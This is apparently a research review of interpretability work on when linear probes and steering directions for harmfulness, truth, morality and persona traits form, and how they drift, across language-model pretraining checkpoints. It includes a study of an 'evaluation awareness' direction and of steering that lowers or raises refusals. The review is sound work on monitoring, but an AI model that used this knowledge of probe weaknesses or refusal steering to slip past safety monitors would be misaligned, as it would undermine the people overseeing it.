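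One check is to run the same probe on an untrained model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four types of probe on true and false statements about animals. On held-out statements, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the pretrained weights, every probe reached 1.0. The probes could not have reached that score by themselves, so pretraining must have contributed to it.

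A probe score that rises above the untrained baseline does not prove that pretraining contributed more than vocabulary. In the untrained OLMo-2 1B, the moral-word probes average 0.59, although word counts alone are enough to reach 0.86. A network with random weights still gives each token its own embedding, so information about the words is present, but a probe trained on a few hundred sentences apparently fails to extract most of it. Training could raise the score by grouping words that occur in similar contexts. Harmfulness probes, by contrast, score near the ceiling on an untrained Olmo 3, so a high score later in that run is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about harm.

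Small test sets make the untrained baseline harder to interpret. When Reblitz-Richardson split the moral words into six categories, the untrained model's best layer scored between 62.5% and 75% in each category on 16 test sentences. Much of the gap above 50% could be chance, because the best of 16 independent classifiers guessing at random on 16 sentences would average about 72%. Layers are not independent, so the true chance level is lower, but still well above 50%.

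### Testing on sentences of a new kind

The compositional pairs allow a stricter test. Reblitz-Richardson divided them into four constructions of 50 pairs each. The first changes the motive, as with the lie above. The second changes the recipient, as when someone gives the last loaf of bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger. The other two change the consequence of an action or the roles of the people in it. For example, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner. He trained the probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of its contrasting words with the others.

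On the finished OLMo-2 1B, the probe averages 0.848 on the held-out construction, while the word-count classifier averages 0.598. The probe scores only slightly higher on unseen pairs from familiar constructions, with 0.858 at layer 7. Even on the role pairs, where words help least, it reaches 0.81.

The concept also becomes readable very early by a stricter test, transfer to a new construction. Transfer is near chance before training, at 0.55, and rises to 0.67 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000. At step 36,000 it is 0.83, so the finished model gained only about two points from roughly 29 times as many tokens.

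This rules out a probe that has only memorised words, but not one that relies on their connotations. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" belong to different constructions but are all pleasant words, while "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant. A probe that had learned pleasantness from three constructions might therefore do well on the fourth. This explanation would also fit the timing, because transfer starts to rise at about the step where sentiment becomes decodable. Word counts are a poor control for connotation because they treat "protect" and "safe" as unrelated.

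The examples with hungry and wealthy strangers are evidence against the pleasantness explanation, because the less pleasant word marks the moral sentence and transfer was still at least 0.80 for every construction. This evidence would be weaker if the probe, like the word-count classifier, received credit for getting the labels consistently backwards. A better control would be a classifier on averaged static word vectors, which place related words close together but do not depend on the rest of the sentence. Reblitz-Richardson also left paraphrase tests, which change the wording but keep the moral content, to future work.

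Negation provides a similar test for truth. A probe might give a high score to "Paris is in France" because the sentence is true or because Paris and France often occur together. Changing it to "Paris is not in France" makes the sentence false but keeps the association. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B (the model with the perfect scores on animals), five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version.

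Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and they attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes. They compared finished models, not checkpoints, but if capability has the same effect within a training run, a truth probe fitted early may mostly detect association. Its direction could later change because the probe has started to detect a different property.

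### What random labels would add

Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can learn without the concept. The simplest version is to shuffle the labels of all the sentences and retrain the probe. A compositional probe in OLMo-2 1B has far more parameters than training examples (320 sentences), so it can normally fit any assignment of labels, and high training accuracy is not evidence that it has found the concept. On held-out sentences with independently shuffled labels, it should score about 50%. A much higher score would suggest an error, such as leakage between the two sets.

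Hewitt and Liang introduced a more revealing version in 2019, called a control task, which gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "betrayed" and "thanked" might go into class 1 and "greeted" and "robbed" into class 0. The probe then has to classify new sentences containing the same words. It can succeed only by recognising the words, because those in each class have no common meaning. If it scores 0.95 on the real labels and 0.90 on the random ones, most of its success may be due to word recognition. That explanation is much less plausible if the second score is 0.55.

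Reblitz-Richardson cites control tasks but doesn't run one. His held-out constructions provide part of the same check, since the contrasting words at test time are mostly new. The standard moral-word probe still lacks this check. Training it on random labels at each of the 37 checkpoints could show whether the rise to 95% reflects growing knowledge of moral words or activations that make any word easier to identify.

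### After accuracy levels off

Once a probe is nearly always right, its accuracy cannot show whether the classes continue to move apart. Reblitz-Richardson makes this criticism of the Amber study: it tracked only accuracy, which stops being informative soon after training begins. His alternative is to measure how much noise a probe can tolerate. He trains it on clean activations, adds random noise to the test activations, and records the critical noise

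σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

where h is the activation and ε adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. He tests seven values of σ, from 0.1 to 100. He calls a layer fragile if a small amount of noise is enough to break the probe.

Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, accuracy on moral words stayed at about 95%, while the mean critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. Late layers also tolerated more noise than early ones, nearly 15 times as much at step 10,000. These results initially suggested that the representation became more fragile over time, which accuracy didn't show, and that it was most robust near the output.

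Most of this was an effect of scale. Suppose every test activation lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at a distance m. Noise with standard deviation σ also has standard deviation σ along the probe's direction, so the accuracy is Φ(m/σ), which falls to 0.6 when σ is about 4m. If all activations become eight times larger, so do m and the noise level at which accuracy falls to 0.6, although the classes are no better separated relative to their spread. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of a coordinate grows about eightfold with depth, from 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones.

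Reblitz-Richardson found this confound himself and repeated the analysis after rescaling each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint. The ratio between late and early layers dropped to about 2. He does not claim that the remaining gap reflects a real difference in robustness, because layers also differ in how evenly their activations spread over the available dimensions. The decline over time disappeared, with the rescaled mean at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

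His results suggest that the confound also affects comparisons between checkpoints at a fixed layer, although he considers raw critical noise safe there and describes the confound as a problem only for comparisons between layers. Raw critical noise fell in early, middle and late layers, and rescaling removed the fall in the overall mean, so the activations must have changed in size between checkpoints as well. Repeating the experiment with new seeds didn't reveal this because all four seeds used the same activations. The decline for the compositional pairs passed a test he had fixed in advance, with four seeds, but it also vanished after rescaling.

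The correction also weakens his criticism of the Amber study. He is right that 95% accuracy leaves little room to see further improvement, but the corrected measure is also flat for moral words. So the separation between the classes may really have stopped changing relative to the scale of the activations, at least over the first 36,000 steps, though the direction could still have rotated.

Critical noise did separate models in a small fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Moral-word accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three. After correction for scale, the copy trained on repeated statements had a critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between it and the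 fables copy runs from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero. The result hints that further training can reduce a probe's margin without affecting its accuracy, but it comes from only three fine-tuning runs.

A harder task can show late progress without any new measure. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports the error of truth probes trained on a million labelled examples from Olmo 3 checkpoints. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage and 0.105 after mid-training. The early plateau therefore comes from using easy sentence pairs and does not apply to every concept. It is still unclear why the compositional and syntax probes level off at 0.77 in OLMo-2 1B. The model may be too small, or the method may be limited because averaging over tokens and layers discards information. Reblitz-Richardson proposes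 repeating the experiment on larger models to find out.

### Frequency in the training data

If vocabulary can explain the early scores, common words and facts should become readable before rare ones. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested a version of this for factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They counted how often both members of each pair appeared in the same training sequence and compared the counts with how linear the relation was inside the model. For two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they reconstructed the training batches so that they could count appearances up to each of eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, they had counts only for the whole dataset.

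Their measure of linearity is not a probe. Let s be the activation at the subject, say France, in a middle layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts the object, Paris. Many non-linear steps lie between the two. The method replaces them with a single linear map plus a constant:

o ≈ W s + b

W is the average, over eight examples of the relation, of the derivative of o with respect to s. To test the map, Merullo and colleagues use it in reverse to calculate a change to s that should switch the model's answer from Paris to, say, Rome. They then make that change inside the model and check whether it outputs Rome. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score. They prefer this score to checking whether the map predicts the model's answer, because an early checkpoint often gives the same answer to everything, which a map can easily reproduce.

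The causality score has a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences of a relation's subject-object pairs. The correlation is weaker for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeds 0.9 once the pairs in a relation have co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The larger models need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

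Merullo and colleagues claim that the link holds at every stage of pretraining. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens were very likely to have a good linear map by then, while rare relations still lacked one much later. Suppose the pairs in one relation co-occur 50,000 times on average over 2 trillion tokens and those in another 1,000 times, both spread evenly. In OLMo-7B, the common relation would reach the threshold after 40 billion tokens and the rare one only at the end. Comparing relations at a single checkpoint matters because counts and training time both increase during a run, so following one relation alone could not separate their effects.

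"Every stage" does not include the beginning of pretraining. In Reblitz-Richardson's run, the moral-word probe levelled off after about 8 billion tokens, long before the first checkpoint in the frequency study. Merullo and colleagues report that linear maps can also form below the threshold, so it is closer to a sufficient condition than a necessary one. They make no causal claim, because that would require retraining the models on data with altered frequencies. Common relations might also be simpler or more uniformly worded.

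A model can complete a fact correctly without representing the relation linearly. In OLMo-7B, pairs of stars and constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average. With five examples in the prompt, the model names the right constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score is only 44%. The gap between accuracy and causality is smaller for most relations and averages 11 percentage points in the final model.

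It is unclear how far this extends to concepts such as harmfulness. For a factual relation, we can count how often each subject and object occur together, but a harmful request has no corresponding object to count. Merullo and colleagues found a weaker correlation with frequency (0.42) for eight commonsense relations, possibly because co-occurrence is a worse measure of how often the text expresses such relations. Frequency is a plausible reason why some directions form earlier than others, but nobody can yet use the training data to predict when the direction for an abstract concept will form.

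### Readable, prominent and used

Even a probe that passes every control may read a minor feature of the activations. In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues pass two known variables through a network with random weights, then recover them with a linear readout. With about 100 output features, the recovery is almost perfect, and a trained network does no better. The networks differ when the features are predicted from the variables instead. The two variables explain only about 20% of the variation in the random network's features, compared with 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

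This result is compatible with the near-chance truth scores from the untrained Llama because the two concern different targets. A random network makes smooth functions of its input easy to read. Whether an animal is a mammal is not a smooth function of the tokens in its name, so a probe can read it only after the network has learned it in training. The simulation is therefore most relevant to concepts that are evident from the wording of the input. Kutluozen and colleagues tested real networks only on images. The share of a language model's activations that a concept such as harmfulness explains at each checkpoint would have to be measured separately.

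A readable concept may also have little influence on what the model writes. Reblitz-Richardson compared readability and influence at three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by intervening on one layer at a time and measuring the effect on morally relevant output. The average effect grew from 0.01 before training to 7.84 halfway through the first stage and 7.95 at its end. In the trained checkpoints, the effect was largest in early layers (5 and 0), while the probes did best around the middle of the network. He treats the comparison as exploratory because he did not check whether the same interventions affect unrelated output just as much, and because so many layers have near-perfect probes that the best layer changes from seed to seed.

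## When do harmfulness and truth directions settle, and do earlier probes read later checkpoints?

Refitted probes show when a concept becomes readable, but not when its direction settles. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi studied both questions for harmfulness in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and also tested earlier directions on later checkpoints. They found that the direction keeps turning during pretraining and turns most at instruction tuning. Even so, directions from checkpoints after roughly the first 6% of the main pretraining stage still separate harmful from harmless prompts in the finished assistant. Their exploratory report was posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 without peer review, and most of its findings are trends in plots, with few exact values.

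The study uses 39 checkpoints. Of these, 28 come from the first pretraining stage, spaced every 1,000 steps up to step 9,000, then every 10,000 up to 90,000, then every 100,000 up to 900,000. Another five come from mid-training and two from long-context training. The last four are the base model, the models after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and the final Instruct model.

The harmful prompts come from BeaverTails, a safety dataset sorted by type of harm. Pace and colleagues used its seven most common categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each has 1,000 training prompts and about 150 test prompts. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca and stay the same at every checkpoint. For each category, Pace and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 15. They also computed a general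 harmfulness direction from a balanced mix of all seven.

### A high score before any training

Pace and colleagues refitted the direction at each checkpoint and found that AUROC was close to its ceiling in all seven categories throughout the run, including near step 0, when the weights are random and the model has learned nothing about harm. They attribute the high early AUROC to vocabulary, which a probe can exploit even in an untrained network.

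To test this, they had a language model paraphrase the test prompts and kept the directions unchanged. At early checkpoints, AUROC in some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Violence and privacy stayed near 1 even at step 0, so the paraphrasing must have left other cues in place, and it may have added some. The instructions for paraphrasing harmful prompts specify the same average length and punctuation as the training prompts, but those for harmless prompts do not. An untrained model could pick up a difference in either.

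The second test used prompts that Wang and colleagues published in 2025. Harmful requests from one outside collection, MaliciousInstruct, still gave unexpectedly high scores at some early checkpoints when compared with ordinary harmless prompts. The test also paired harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench with "cleaned" versions, which replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure. On these pairs, however, the untrained model was near chance and AUROC rose over training, much as one would expect if the model were learning about harm.

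In a third comparison, the harmless versions were also paraphrased, and the high early scores returned. Only the phrasing of the harmless prompts had changed, which is strong evidence that sentence form alone can produce a good score. The cleaned pairs are therefore the most informative of these tests about when Olmo 3 begins to represent harm.

The same problem affects the rest of the study. All of its directions come from BeaverTails and Alpaca, so each combines harmfulness with whatever else distinguishes the two datasets. Whether a direction stays stable or rotates, the cause could be its style component.

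### How far the direction turns

Pace and colleagues computed the cosine between the general harmfulness directions of every pair of checkpoints. Directions from checkpoints close together in training are always more similar than those from checkpoints further apart. The similarity falls unevenly, and the matrix of cosines has three visible blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and the three post-trained models. The largest single change comes between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The direction then stays almost the same through preference tuning and in the Instruct model.

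Uneven spacing could produce some of this pattern. The first stage lasts 1,413,814 steps, according to Reblitz-Richardson, so 19 of the 39 checkpoints come from its first 6%. A direction that turned at a constant rate would hardly move between those 19, so they would look like a block even without a distinct transition at its edge. The study also has no checkpoint from the last 36% of the stage. It covers the later stages better, with final checkpoints at step 40,000 of mid-training and step 10,000 of long-context training. Those stages end at steps 47,600 and 11,921, according to the checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

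Pace and colleagues reply that the boundaries within pretraining fall inside evenly spaced groups of checkpoints, not where the spacing changes. This defence is reasonable, but they judge the boundaries by eye. They also acknowledge that the defence doesn't cover the jump at supervised fine-tuning, because they don't know how many steps separate the models on either side of it.

Part of that jump could also come from the input, if the prompt format changed between the base model and the post-trained models. Pace and colleagues don't state whether the post-trained models received the prompts in a chat format or which token's activations they used.

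A similar jump occurs for a different concept, so it is not specific to harmfulness or BeaverTails. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) computed a direction for whether Olmo 3 is talking to a real user or an evaluator, as the difference of means over 16 pairs of prompts. The cosine between the base model's direction and that of any post-trained model is 0.72 (44°) for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 (34°) for the 32-billion one. Among the post-trained models, it is at least 0.998. The size of the jump is less certain, since 16 pairs give a noisy direction and the base model's direction also classified prompts less well. A noisier estimate at the base model would lower the cosine even without any rotation.

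The best comparison for pretraining itself is *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which studied four character traits at 17 pretraining checkpoints of the same Olmo 3 model. Each checkpoint continued a text about a character with the trait, such as an evil one, and a text about a character with the opposite trait. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended character. For evil, the persona vector is the mean activation over the tokens of the remaining evil continuations minus the mean over those of the harmless ones.

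The first vectors could be extracted after 0.22% of pretraining, around step 3,000. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining is then about 0.3, an angle of 73°. This similarity rises steadily, with the largest changes early. The sycophancy vector moves less than the others, and the vectors for evil and impoliteness follow parallel paths.

These early angles probably overstate how far the directions turned. Each checkpoint generates its own continuations, so the text used to compute the vector changes along with the weights. Each trait also starts with only 100 continuations, and fewer of them pass the filter at early checkpoints, which leaves fewer to average. The harmfulness study avoids both problems by using fixed prompts, but its BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts also differ in style.

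| Study | Concept | Text behind each direction | Cosines between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace and colleagues | Harmfulness | 1,000 prompts per class in each category, the same at every checkpoint | Three blocks, with the largest change from base model to supervised fine-tuning |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Evil, sycophancy, impoliteness, humour | Up to 100 continuations per trait, written by each checkpoint itself | About 0.3 between the earliest usable checkpoint and the end of pretraining |
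| Heidari and colleagues | Being evaluated | 16 pairs of prompts, the same for every model | 0.72 from the 7-billion-parameter base model to its post-trained versions, at least 0.998 among those |

All three kinds of direction change after researchers can first extract them, and none of the studies identifies a training step after which the harmfulness direction stops rotating.

### How much of this could be noise?

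Pace and colleagues report no noise ceiling. To estimate one, they would need a split-half comparison like the one in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which follows 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models.

The harmfulness study already contains what is needed for an estimate. Let V_h and V_s be the average squared distances of the harmful and harmless prompts from their own class centres, n the number of prompts per class, and |v| the measured length of the direction. The expected squared length of the sampling error is

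E|e|² = (V_h + V_s) / n

and the noise ceiling is roughly

1 − E|e|² / |v|²

With 1,000 prompts per class, the ceiling on the cosine falls below 0.9 only if a typical prompt's distance from its own class's centre is more than about seven times the distance between the two centres. For round clouds in 100 dimensions with centres three standard deviations apart, that ratio would be 3.3 and the ceiling 0.98. Noise is therefore unlikely to account for large drops in the cosine, although the ratio could be much higher at some early checkpoints. Pace and colleagues plot the spread and the length at every checkpoint, so they could calculate the ceiling without collecting new activations.

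### Do the categories move together?

The seven categories have different harmfulness directions. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs form a fairly tight cluster, privacy is the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination are in between. The cosine similarity between each category's direction and the general harmfulness direction changes sharply between step 0 and about step 1,000, then stays nearly flat for the rest of pretraining. During supervised fine-tuning, the privacy and hate speech directions move somewhat closer to the general one.

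The timing of the change is less precise in comparisons between pairs of categories, because Pace and colleagues show them for only six checkpoints. Some of the structure is visible at step 0, before the model has learned anything, so it must come from the prompts. The largest change occurs between step 0 and step 100,000.

The way the directions are constructed makes them look more closely related than they are. The general direction is an average that includes every category, so each category is partly compared with itself. If the seven directions were perpendicular and equally long, each would still have a cosine of 1/√7, or 0.38, with their average. All seven also use the same harmless prompts, which can raise the cosines between them, as shared neutral sentences did for Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral concepts.

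Shared harmless prompts also make the directions turn together. If h_k is the centre of category k and s the centre of the Alpaca prompts, the direction is

v_k = h_k − s

If the harmless centre s moves, all seven directions change at once, even if the harmful centres stay where they are. The nearly identical cosine matrices of the seven categories are therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than they seem. A better test would compare differences between categories, because the harmless centre cancels out in v_j − v_k = h_j − h_k. Pace and colleagues have released the class centres, so other researchers can run this test.

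They do have another reason to suspect a change in the whole activation space. When they measured how far each class centre moves from one checkpoint to the next, the harmless centre, like the harmful ones, made a large jump at the start and several smaller ones later, with little movement in between. Learning about harm shouldn't move the centre of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a general change is plausible. But centres can move equally far in different directions, and if they had all moved by the same vector, every harmfulness direction would have stayed unchanged.

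The study reports AUROC only, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an old threshold would produce as the harmless centre moves.

Pace and colleagues also argue that a direction's length settles before its angle, with training roughly setting the scale first and rotating the directions later. The lengths change a great deal early in training and then stay in a narrow range, with small changes when a new stage begins, while the cosines continue to fall. The contrast may be less sharp than this, because the persona vectors also turned fastest at the start, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that the overall size of Olmo 3's activations varies substantially during pretraining, which affects length but not angle.

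The average squared distance from prompts to their class centre falls by several orders of magnitude during training, and Pace and colleagues suggest that this tighter clustering alone could improve later AUROC scores. It would do so only if the spread shrank relative to the gap between the classes. The same issue of scale affected Reblitz-Richardson's critical noise.

### Old directions on new checkpoints

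Pace and colleagues took general harmfulness directions from several points in training and, without refitting them, computed the AUROC of each at all checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000, less than 1% of the way through the first stage, work well on later pretraining checkpoints but degrade on the post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 onward, or 6% of the way through the stage, work well on both. Directions from the post-trained models also work on pretraining checkpoints from about step 80,000 onward.

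The early directions score lower after instruction tuning, which is a clear case of drift. A direction refitted to the post-trained models scores near the ceiling on the same kind of prompts, so the two classes are still linearly separable in those models.

What happens around step 80,000 is less clear. Pace and colleagues suggest, without settling the question, that the final directions become recognisable in the middle of pretraining. Gradual drift followed by a large turn could produce the same result. Suppose the early direction is 60° from the base model's direction and the later one 20°, and instruction tuning turns the direction by another 44° at right angles to the earlier drift. With round clouds four standard deviations apart, the AUROC of the early direction falls from 0.92 on the base model to 0.85 after tuning. The later direction falls from 0.996 to 0.97, which would still count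 as working well. The 44° is borrowed from evaluation awareness and the other angles are invented, but the example shows that the threshold doesn't require a special event at step 80,000.

The test's main weakness is that it reuses BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts. An untrained model can already separate these, so a frozen direction may work because differences in vocabulary and style remain readable along that direction, which would not show that it detects harmfulness in later models. The cleaned pairs from AdvBench and HarmBench would be a much better test set, and the directions and prompts needed to run this test already exist.

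The direction from step 0, before the model had learned anything, performs poorly on other early checkpoints but gradually reaches a high AUROC on later ones. Pace and colleagues attribute this to superficial cues that even a crude direction can detect once the activations are well organised.

Their experiment with random labels suggests that luck may also contribute. They shuffled the harmful and harmless labels of the training prompts, computed a direction, and tested it on the correctly labelled test set. The AUROC averaged 0.51 over 20 repetitions, close to chance, but individual runs at later checkpoints scored very high or very low.

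This happens because shuffling rarely balances the groups perfectly. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts in the two random groups typically differs by about two percentage points. The difference between the groups' means therefore includes a small component along the true harmfulness direction, with a random sign. If the harmful and harmless prompts form tight clusters far apart, this component can outweigh everything else in the vector, and the AUROC ends up close to 1 or 0.

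A single high score on a late checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that an old direction contained the concept. The step-0 result comes from one training run and one direction. Judging it requires comparing its AUROC with the spread from the random labels at the same checkpoint, as well as with 0.5. The results for directions from steps 1,000 to 80,000 are less likely to be due to luck, because several of these directions work and all have the right sign.

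### Truth, and the choice of layer

For comparison, Pace and colleagues extracted a truth direction at each checkpoint from the "cities" data, which contains statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Its AUROC rises over pretraining, whereas the AUROC for harmfulness starts near the ceiling. Much of the rise comes early, so quickly that they hesitate to treat it as understanding of truth. The truth curve also lacks the dips that appear in several of the harmfulness plots.

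They believe the datasets explain the contrast better than the concepts do, and they are probably right. True and false statements about cities share a sentence pattern and most of their vocabulary, so little separates them in an untrained model. The comparison covers only refitted directions, so it doesn't show when the truth direction settles.

Progress is slower on a harder truth task. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports that the error of truth probes on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, measured as 1 minus AUROC, falls from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage, 0.072 in the released base model and 0.062 after post-training. At both model sizes, nearly all of the improvement from post-training occurs by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and with a million labels the probes' errors on the three post-trained checkpoints are within 0.002 of each other. This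 timing is consistent with the jump in the harmfulness and evaluation-awareness directions, but these probes, too, were refitted at every checkpoint.

The choice of layer affects the results for both concepts. Pace and colleagues picked layer 15 because the general harmfulness direction scored highest there in the Instruct model, then kept that layer for every checkpoint, although it may not have been the best one earlier in training. They also chose it using scores from the easy test set, on which several layers may have been almost equally good. They then used the same layer for truth. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that the best layer for truth in seven Qwen2.5 models was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network, whereas layer 15 is less than halfway through the 32 layers of Olmo 3 7B.

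Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show how much a truth probe's results can depend on the layer. They fitted a separate probe to the cities data at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has 32 layers. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But at layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the probes no longer reversed the ranking, and the truth direction changed sharply.

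The finding raises an alternative explanation for drift at a fixed layer, which is that the shift from surface features to truth could move to an earlier layer during training. If the shift happens at layer 18 early in training and at layer 12 in the finished model, the direction measured at layer 15 would represent a surface feature at first and truth later. It would turn a long way even if the truth direction were stable at the layers where the model had formed it. Nobody has tested this in Olmo 3. The test would require directions from every layer at every checkpoint, which is also the simplest way to find out whether the three blocks are specific to layer 15.

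### Old directions as steering vectors

Pace and colleagues also tested whether old directions affect what the finished model writes. They added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the Instruct model as it answered a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. They multiplied the directions by ±1, ±1.5 and ±2, with positive values pushing towards harmfulness. Another model classified each answer as a refusal, compliance or incoherent text. Without steering, the Instruct model refused about 31% of the questions.

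Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make the answers incoherent. Pace and colleagues first suspected that these vectors were too long, but the vectors still didn't control refusals reliably after rescaling. Directions from about step 100,000 onward had modest, predictable effects at low strength, and those from post-trained models worked much better. This pattern roughly matches the frozen-probe results on the post-trained models. With only six checkpoints, the step at which directions become usable is uncertain.

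Steering towards harmfulness raised refusal rates to very high levels, sometimes close to 100%, while steering away from it lowered them only slightly. Part of this difference arises because a starting refusal rate of 31% can rise by 69 percentage points but fall by only 31. Pace and colleagues interpret the rest as a sign that harmfulness is only one cause of refusal, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Pace and colleagues mention no control with random vectors of the same length, so some of the increase in refusals might come from disturbing the model rather than from the harmfulness direction.

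The persona study reached a different conclusion about early directions in the same model. Vectors from around step 3,000 already changed how strongly the Instruct model expressed a trait, although later vectors had larger effects. The two studies measure different behaviour. Persona vectors also come from text that the model wrote in character, while harmfulness directions come from prompts it only read. But when Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the persona experiment on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, vectors for the evil trait from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Instruct version.

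### How little other evidence there is

No published study appears to have trained a truth or sentiment probe on one pretraining checkpoint of Pythia or OLMo and tested it, unchanged, on the others. In the closest work on truthfulness, Qian and colleagues covered all 360 Amber checkpoints but trained a new probe at each one. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), the closest work on sentiment, tracks the cosines of emotion vectors across CrystalCoder checkpoints.

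*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies frozen truth probes to fine-tuned versions of several models, including Olmo 3 32B. The probes are built from pairs of true and false statements about translations, number comparisons, general facts and cities. Because fine-tuning starts from a finished model, the experiment can't show whether a truth probe from early pretraining would still work at the end of pretraining.

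The evidence that an early probe can read later pretraining checkpoints therefore comes mainly from one concept, one layer and one training run, and an untrained model can already distinguish the test prompts. The change in direction at instruction tuning is better supported because it appears for two concepts and, for evaluation awareness, at two model sizes. However, all the models belong to the Olmo 3 family and share much of their training recipe.

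## When does a direction become usable for steering?

A probe reads activations, whereas steering changes them and works only if later layers respond to the change. A probe can therefore detect a concept at a checkpoint where adding the concept's direction has no useful effect. Two main studies have followed steering through pretraining, one in CrystalCoder for emotions and one in Pythia for associations given in the prompt. In both, steering does little at early checkpoints and much more at late ones. The steering vectors also improved, so it is less clear that the models themselves became easier to steer.

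### Why a readable direction may not steer

Suppose we steer with strength α along a unit direction v, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. Let m be the model's preference for an angry word over a calm one, measured as the difference between their logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For small edits,

change in m ≈ α (g · v)

where g is the gradient of m with respect to h. It depends on the weights of the later layers, which a probe never uses.

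For example, suppose the activations of angry texts cluster tightly around (2, 0.1) and those of calm texts around (−2, −0.1). A probe can separate them almost perfectly by the first coordinate. But if the later layers use only the second coordinate, g is (0, 1), and each unit of steering from the calm centre towards the angry one raises m by only 0.05. Raising m by 1 takes 20 units of steering, about five times the distance between the centres, and the output may well become incoherent before it becomes angry.

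Training can improve steering by making the estimate of v less noisy or by turning the true direction towards g. It can also change the later layers so that g turns towards v, in which case the direction becomes usable without moving.

Even in finished models, a probe can read a concept from a direction that does not work for steering. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe best detects a conversation partner's inferred expertise at layer 8, but injecting the corresponding activation difference there has no effect on the output. Injecting the same difference starts to affect the output near layer 36. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), difference-of-means steering fails when the separating direction does not align with the projection that produces the logits.

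How well a direction steers also depends on the method used to find it. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as a singular or plural subject, swapped the activations' components along a single direction, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the one that fits the other sentence. On 29 tasks in Pythia-1B, the average effect, as a log odds-ratio, was 3.66 for probe weights, 3.17 for the difference of means and 2.07 for the first principal component, the axis along which the activations vary most. The Fisher direction, which is designed to separate the classes, averaged only 0.29. One likely reason is that it gives more weight to axes along which activations barely vary, so the swap hardly moves the activation. Estimating the covariance matrix from 400 examples also adds noise.

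Readability is still a useful guide to steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that simple measures of class separation correlate strongly with steerability, even after controlling for layer and dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also links steering success to properties of the activations used to compute the vector. But a correlation across concepts and datasets does not show when during training a readable direction becomes usable for steering.

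### Emotions in CrystalCoder

*Linear Steerability in Language Models* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest series of steering tests. It is the published version of *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* She, Li and colleagues call it the first longitudinal study of linear steerability across training, although Qian and colleagues had already taken steering vectors from pretraining checkpoints in 2024.

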